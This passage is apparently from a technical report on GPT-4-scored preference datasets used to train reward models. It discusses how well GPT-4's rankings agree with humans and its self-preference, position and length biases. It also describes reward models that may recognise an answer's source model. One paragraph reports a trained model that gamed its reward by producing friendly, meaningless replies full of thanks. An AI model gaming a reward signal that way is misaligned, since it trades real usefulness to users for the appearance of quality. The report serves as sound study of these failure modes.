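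ROPO outperformed DPO even when no labels were reversed, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the datasets already contain many wrong labels. This is weak evidence, because ROPO also trains on new answers that DPO doesn't use. On UltraFeedback, a later dataset scored by GPT-4, ROPO reached 91.1% with the new answers but 89.4% without them, compared with 90.6% for DPO.

### Training libraries and the Chinese version

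LLaMA Factory is an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning language models that also supports reward modelling, PPO and DPO. A 2025 copy of its documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *LLaMA Factory*, lists the English and Chinese versions of the Microsoft release among the datasets for supervised fine-tuning. That entry covers GPT-4's example answers, so it isn't evidence that the toolkit's users train reward models on GPT-4's scores.

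It is unclear where a Chinese version of the comparisons came from. *COIG-P* lists GPT-4-LLM as a Chinese preference dataset and cites the Microsoft paper as its source. But the repository's file list, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, includes only one Chinese file, which holds GPT-4's answers to the translated instructions. The list also has a single comparison file, with no mention of Chinese. Either someone translated the comparisons later, or the COIG-P researchers mistook the Chinese answers for preference data.

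*COIG-P* also marks the dataset as lacking a quality check, meaning that the dataset's creators never trained a model on it to show that it helps with a practical task. The paper reports that most existing Chinese preference datasets made models worse. Peng and colleagues at Microsoft did test their reward model on Chinese text, but only indirectly. GPT-4 translated LLaMA-GPT4's English answers into Chinese and scored them against its own Chinese answers. They report a relative score of 94% for the top-ranked answers and 90% for single ones. Because LLaMA-GPT4 wrote the answers in English, the test gives little evidence of how well a reward model trained on the data would rank answers written in Chinese.

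## How far can GPT-4's rankings stand in for human preferences?

Reward models learned to predict GPT-4's rankings very accurately, so their value depends on how well those rankings match human preferences. On average, GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The greater risk is that GPT-4's errors consistently favour certain kinds of answer, because a reward model learns those errors too.

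### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

In the closest check on the comparison data, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023, *Tuna*) had the March 2023 version of GPT-4 rank sets of four answers to Alpaca instructions. People also ranked the answers to 50 of these instructions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With four answers, swapping one neighbouring pair gives 0.8, and swapping the top two and the bottom two gives 0.6. GPT-4 and the human annotators therefore agreed on roughly four or five of the six pairs of answers in a typical set. That is close to the 72.6% rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other for InstructGPT.

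Human agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers labelled each pair of answers a win, a loss or a tie. Two workers gave the same label on 57.7% of pairs, but they directly contradicted each other on only 15.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's rankings lead to answers that people like. They trained Alpaca on 13,000 rankings of its own answers, then had people rank five systems' replies to the 80 Vicuna questions, with five points for first place and one for last. The new model averaged 3.15 points and the original Alpaca 2.13. The GPT-4 rankings cost about $380, while the researchers estimated that human comparisons would cost $1,500 per thousand instructions, or almost $20,000 for 13,000.

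Agreement with people depends on the prompt as well as the judge. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 matched the validation labels more often than ChatGPT or Google's PaLM 2 did. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a judge disagrees with people much more when asked which summary is better than when asked which one covers the important points without unimportant details. Since Peng and colleagues didn't publish their rating prompt, the *Tuna* result is only a rough guide to their labels.

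Newer judges do well on clear cases. For *COIG-P*, a 2025 Chinese dataset, eight language models scored the answers, and the researchers kept only pairs with a sufficient gap in score. Two postgraduate students then checked 240 pairs and accepted 90.83% of them. They had to decide whether the chosen answer was correct and better than the rejected one, so they probably knew which answer the judges had chosen, and this may have raised the figure. The check also didn't cover the removed pairs, whose scores were closer.

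### Self-preference

In every set of three, GPT-4 scored one of its own answers against answers from two weaker models. If GPT-4 scores its own answers too generously, they come first partly because they are better and partly because of that bias, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes.

GPT-4's preference for its own answers probably does harm mostly in a minority of pairs. Suppose GPT-4 adds one point to its own answers. An answer that deserves a 9 still beats one that deserves a 6, and the extra point has no effect because the reward model's loss uses only the order. But a GPT-4 answer that deserves a 7 now ties with one that deserves an 8, and a larger bias would reverse the label. Self-preference therefore removes or corrupts the pairs that could have been used to train a reward model to score an answer in GPT-4's style lower when it is worse. The pairs between GPT-3.5 and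 OPT-IML are safer, though GPT-4 might still favour GPT-3.5's answers if they resemble its own.

In the Microsoft team's evaluations, crowd workers rated LLaMA-GPT4 as similar to GPT-4 on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Peng and colleagues concluded that the two performed comparably. But GPT-4 scored its own answers well above LLaMA-GPT4's. The two evaluations used different questions, which may explain part of the difference, and GPT-4 may also have favored its own answers. It is at least as likely that the crowd workers missed errors in fluent answers, because a 7-billion-parameter model could hardly have matched GPT-4's knowledge. When people misjudge quality, GPT-4's rankings can differ from their preferences and still be correct.

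One remedy is to use several judges. *COIG-P* warns that a judge may favour answers that resemble its own, and criticises UltraFeedback for relying on a single judge. *COIG-P* uses eight judges, but they also wrote some of the answers, so this reduces self-preference without removing it. If the eight scores are averaged, an extra point from a judge to its own answer raises that answer's score by an eighth of a point. Averaging doesn't help with a bias that all eight share, such as a preference for long answers.

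### Position bias

Santacroce and colleagues gave up comparing two answers in one prompt because swapping their order changed GPT-4's choice "by a large margin". They give no figure, and they were testing their own prompt, not the labels in the comparison data. But Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate several answers together, so the order of the answers could have affected their scores too.

The harm from position bias depends on the order of the answers in GPT-4's prompt, which was not reported. If the order was random, position bias added random errors, which largely average out over many pairs. If GPT-4's own answer always came first, a bias toward the first answer would have had the same effect as self-preference, and a reward model trained on the rankings would have learned to prefer GPT-4's style.

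By 2025, having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, was an established precaution. The evaluation in *RICo* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, counts a win only if a model wins in both orders or wins one and ties the other. If it wins one and loses one, the result is a tie. With three answers, rotating the order would put each answer in each position once, but it would take 156,000 requests to GPT-4 instead of 52,000. Scoring each answer separately would also take 156,000 requests and would remove the effect of order, but the judge can still favour its own answers or longer ones.

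### Length bias

GPT-4's answers tend to be longer than GPT-3.5's, so a judge biased towards length will favour GPT-4 for a reason unrelated to self-preference. Some long answers deserve to win because they contain more useful detail, but others are just wordier. When Peng and colleagues tested models on Unnatural Instructions tasks with short reference answers, GPT-4 and LLaMA-GPT4 often gave the right answer but added conversational wording. Alpaca had the highest average overlap with the reference answers.

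The *Tuna* experiments show how length bias can pass from GPT-4 to a model trained on its rankings. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter ranking model on their 13,000 GPT-4 rankings and found that it had inherited GPT-4's bias towards longer outputs. They had it rank Alpaca's answers to all 52,000 instructions, and trained Alpaca on the result. They then compared this version with the one trained directly on GPT-4's rankings, using GPT-4's verdicts on the Vicuna questions and scores on Super-Natural Instructions, a set of 119 tasks with reference answers:

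| Further training for Alpaca | Wins over original Alpaca, judged by GPT-4 | Task score without examples | Task score with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 | 44.5 |
| 13,000 rankings by GPT-4 | 74% | 37.7 | 46.6 |
| 52,000 rankings by the ranking model | 75% | 34.2 | 40.1 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained versions as equally good, even though the second scored lower than the original Alpaca on tasks with known answers. The task score measures word overlap with those answers, so it penalises padding as well as mistakes, and the second version may have been wordier without being wrong more often. Either way, GPT-4's ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. Most published tests of the GPT-4-LLM reward models also use GPT-4 as the judge.

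Human preferences can also show length bias. Santacroce and colleagues found that the most upvoted answers on StackExchange were longer on average, "leading to trivial reward models".

Length may also explain part of the disagreement between Santacroce and colleagues' reward models and GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. Their grading prompt told GPT-4 that a better answer is more concise, while the original rankings may have favoured longer ones. If a reward model learned to favour length, PPO would have produced longer answers, and GPT-4 would have marked them down. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that PPO encouraged longer text on Reddit summaries, but they don't report answer lengths for the GPT-4 data, so this explanation remains a guess.

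### Did the reward models learn to recognise the source?

The reward models' accuracy of 92% to 95% on held-out pairs may be a poor measure of how well they judge quality. The three source models differ greatly in strength and probably in style. Santacroce and colleagues paired only the top-scoring answer with each of the others. If GPT-4's answer came first for 95% of instructions, a reward model could correctly rank at least 95% of the pairs that include a GPT-4 answer by recognising GPT-4's writing, without checking whether any answer was true or useful.

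Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly on this data. It fits the finding that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did almost as well as one with 7 billion parameters, since recognising a style should be easier than checking facts. Other possible explanations are that weak answers are so much worse that even a small model can tell, or that GPT-4's labels are more consistent than human ones. If two people agree on only about 73% of pairs, no reward model can predict one person's choices with 93% accuracy. Recognising style also can't be the full explanation, given the Microsoft team's reranking test on a single model's answers.

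*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows in an experiment that a reward model can score answers by the style of the model that wrote them. Each query asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a brief answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. When each query contained one answer from each model and most annotators preferred GPT-4's, the reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query contained three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even though a large majority of annotators still preferred GPT-4's.

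The reversal happens because GPT-4's votes are split among its three answers. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and each picks one of its answers at random. Each GPT-4 answer then gets about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The standard model treats the four answers as unrelated options, so it gives the highest reward to the GPT-3.5 answer, which was chosen most often. The Microsoft data avoids this particular failure because each source model wrote one answer and GPT-4 scored all three.

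Using more source models makes recognition less useful. *COIG-P* drew pairs at random from the answers of 15 models and trained a reward model on half of the dataset. On pairs that people had checked, the reward model chose the right answer 69.7% of the time overall and 79.1% of the time for ordinary chat. Both figures are well below the accuracies on the Microsoft data. This fits the hypothesis, but the language, tasks and training also differed.

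However, harder pairs are not always better for training. The COIG-P researchers tried different minimum score gaps for pairs from 1,000 prompts and trained a model on the pairs that remained. Performance generally improved as the minimum rose to 2 points, then declined. The closest pairs probably contain too many wrong labels, while a dataset of only very unequal pairs leaves out distinctions that a model needs to learn.

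Li and colleagues sampled all four answers from the model they were going to train, and resampled answers that were too similar. Because the answers came from one model, the judge could not rank them by recognizing their source. The judge also saw the kinds of answers and mistakes that the model actually produces.

Other experiments show what can go wrong without such answers. Yuan and colleagues used a reward model that ranked 68.5% of held-out human comparisons correctly, and repeatedly sampled new answers from the language model as it trained. The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.24 for answers that people had preferred. But the model had learned to produce friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks and offers of help. A penalty for drifting from the starting model brought the reward down to −0.86 and made the language more normal. Wang and colleagues at Google trained a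 model to improve another model's answers. It failed when they trained it only on answers from the original dataset. They attribute the failure to the lack of training answers from the model it was supposed to improve.

### What the comparisons leave out

The prompts are all single Alpaca instructions, so a reward model trained on them gets no examples of how an assistant should handle a follow-up question or a correction. Li and colleagues suspect that the prompts also lack variety, because text-davinci-003 wrote them using examples from a small pool of seed tasks. When they trained on rankings derived from text-davinci-003's probabilities, 13,000 instructions were enough for two of their three benchmarks.

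Training on a variety of prompts made a difference for COIG-P, which covers chat, logic, mathematics, coding, role-play and fiction. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10, one model rose from 4.96 to 5.37 after training on the whole dataset. It reached only 4.97 after training on just the chat pairs, which make up 70% of the dataset, and fell to 4.76 after training only on mathematics.

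Another limit is that GPT-4 gives each answer a single overall score. An answer can be helpful but dishonest, and the score doesn't show how GPT-4 weighed the two. This seems to matter, because in the crowd workers' evaluation of the fine-tuned models, the model that clearly won on helpfulness came slightly behind on honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4's reasons would help a user spot a bad judgment, but the release has no documented field for them. Li and colleagues did read GPT-4's explanations for its rankings and found them plausible.

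Yuan and colleagues trained an assistant called Wombat on Alpaca prompts, in work that also appeared in April 2023.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Judge | What the judge scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-LLM | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML | GPT-4 | Overall quality, from 1 to 10 |
| Wombat | ChatGPT (two answers), text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca | ChatGPT | Relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, from 1 to 5 each |
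| Tuna | The model to be trained (four answers) | GPT-4 | Three criteria that depend on the type of task, from 0 to 5 each |
| UltraFeedback | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Four separate dimensions |
| COIG-P | 15 models | Eight models | Quality, using a different prompt for each field |

Wombat has the same self-preference problem as the Microsoft data, since ChatGPT scored two of its own answers in each set. Its scoring criteria do include safety, but Yuan and colleagues added the four scores for training. An answer that scores 2 for correctness but 5 for relevance, coherence and safety therefore totals 17 and ranks above a fully correct answer that scores 4, 3 and 4 on the other criteria, which totals 16.

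UltraFeedback gives each answer four separate scores, so users can decide how much each should count. COIG-P, which names UltraFeedback as its inspiration, objects that this makes it hard to choose good pairs. Either the judge, the dataset's creators or its users must weigh honesty against helpfulness.

### How researchers evaluate reward models now

Researchers now test reward models on separate benchmarks with checked answers, as well as on held-out pairs from the training data, where a model can score well by learning the judge's habits. The Allen Institute for AI released one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, in 2025. On most of its questions, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with pairs. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

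Benchmarks checked by people can still be biased. For COIG-P's Chinese Reward Benchmark, three postgraduates reviewed pairs of answers and kept 1,040 in which the chosen answer was correct and better. GPT-4o picked the chosen answer in 86.7% of them, Claude 3.5 in 74.1%, and five existing reward models in 44% to 66%. But the reviewers kept only pairs on which they agreed with the language model judges, one of which was GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's score probably overstates how often it agrees with people.

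A second kind of test measures whether a reward model helps train a better language model. *COIG-P* used its reward model to filter preference pairs, then trained a language model on the remaining pairs. That model scored 5.26 on AlignBench, compared with 5.28 when GPT-4o did the filtering. GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, so this comparison is partly circular, as the Microsoft team's reranking test was.
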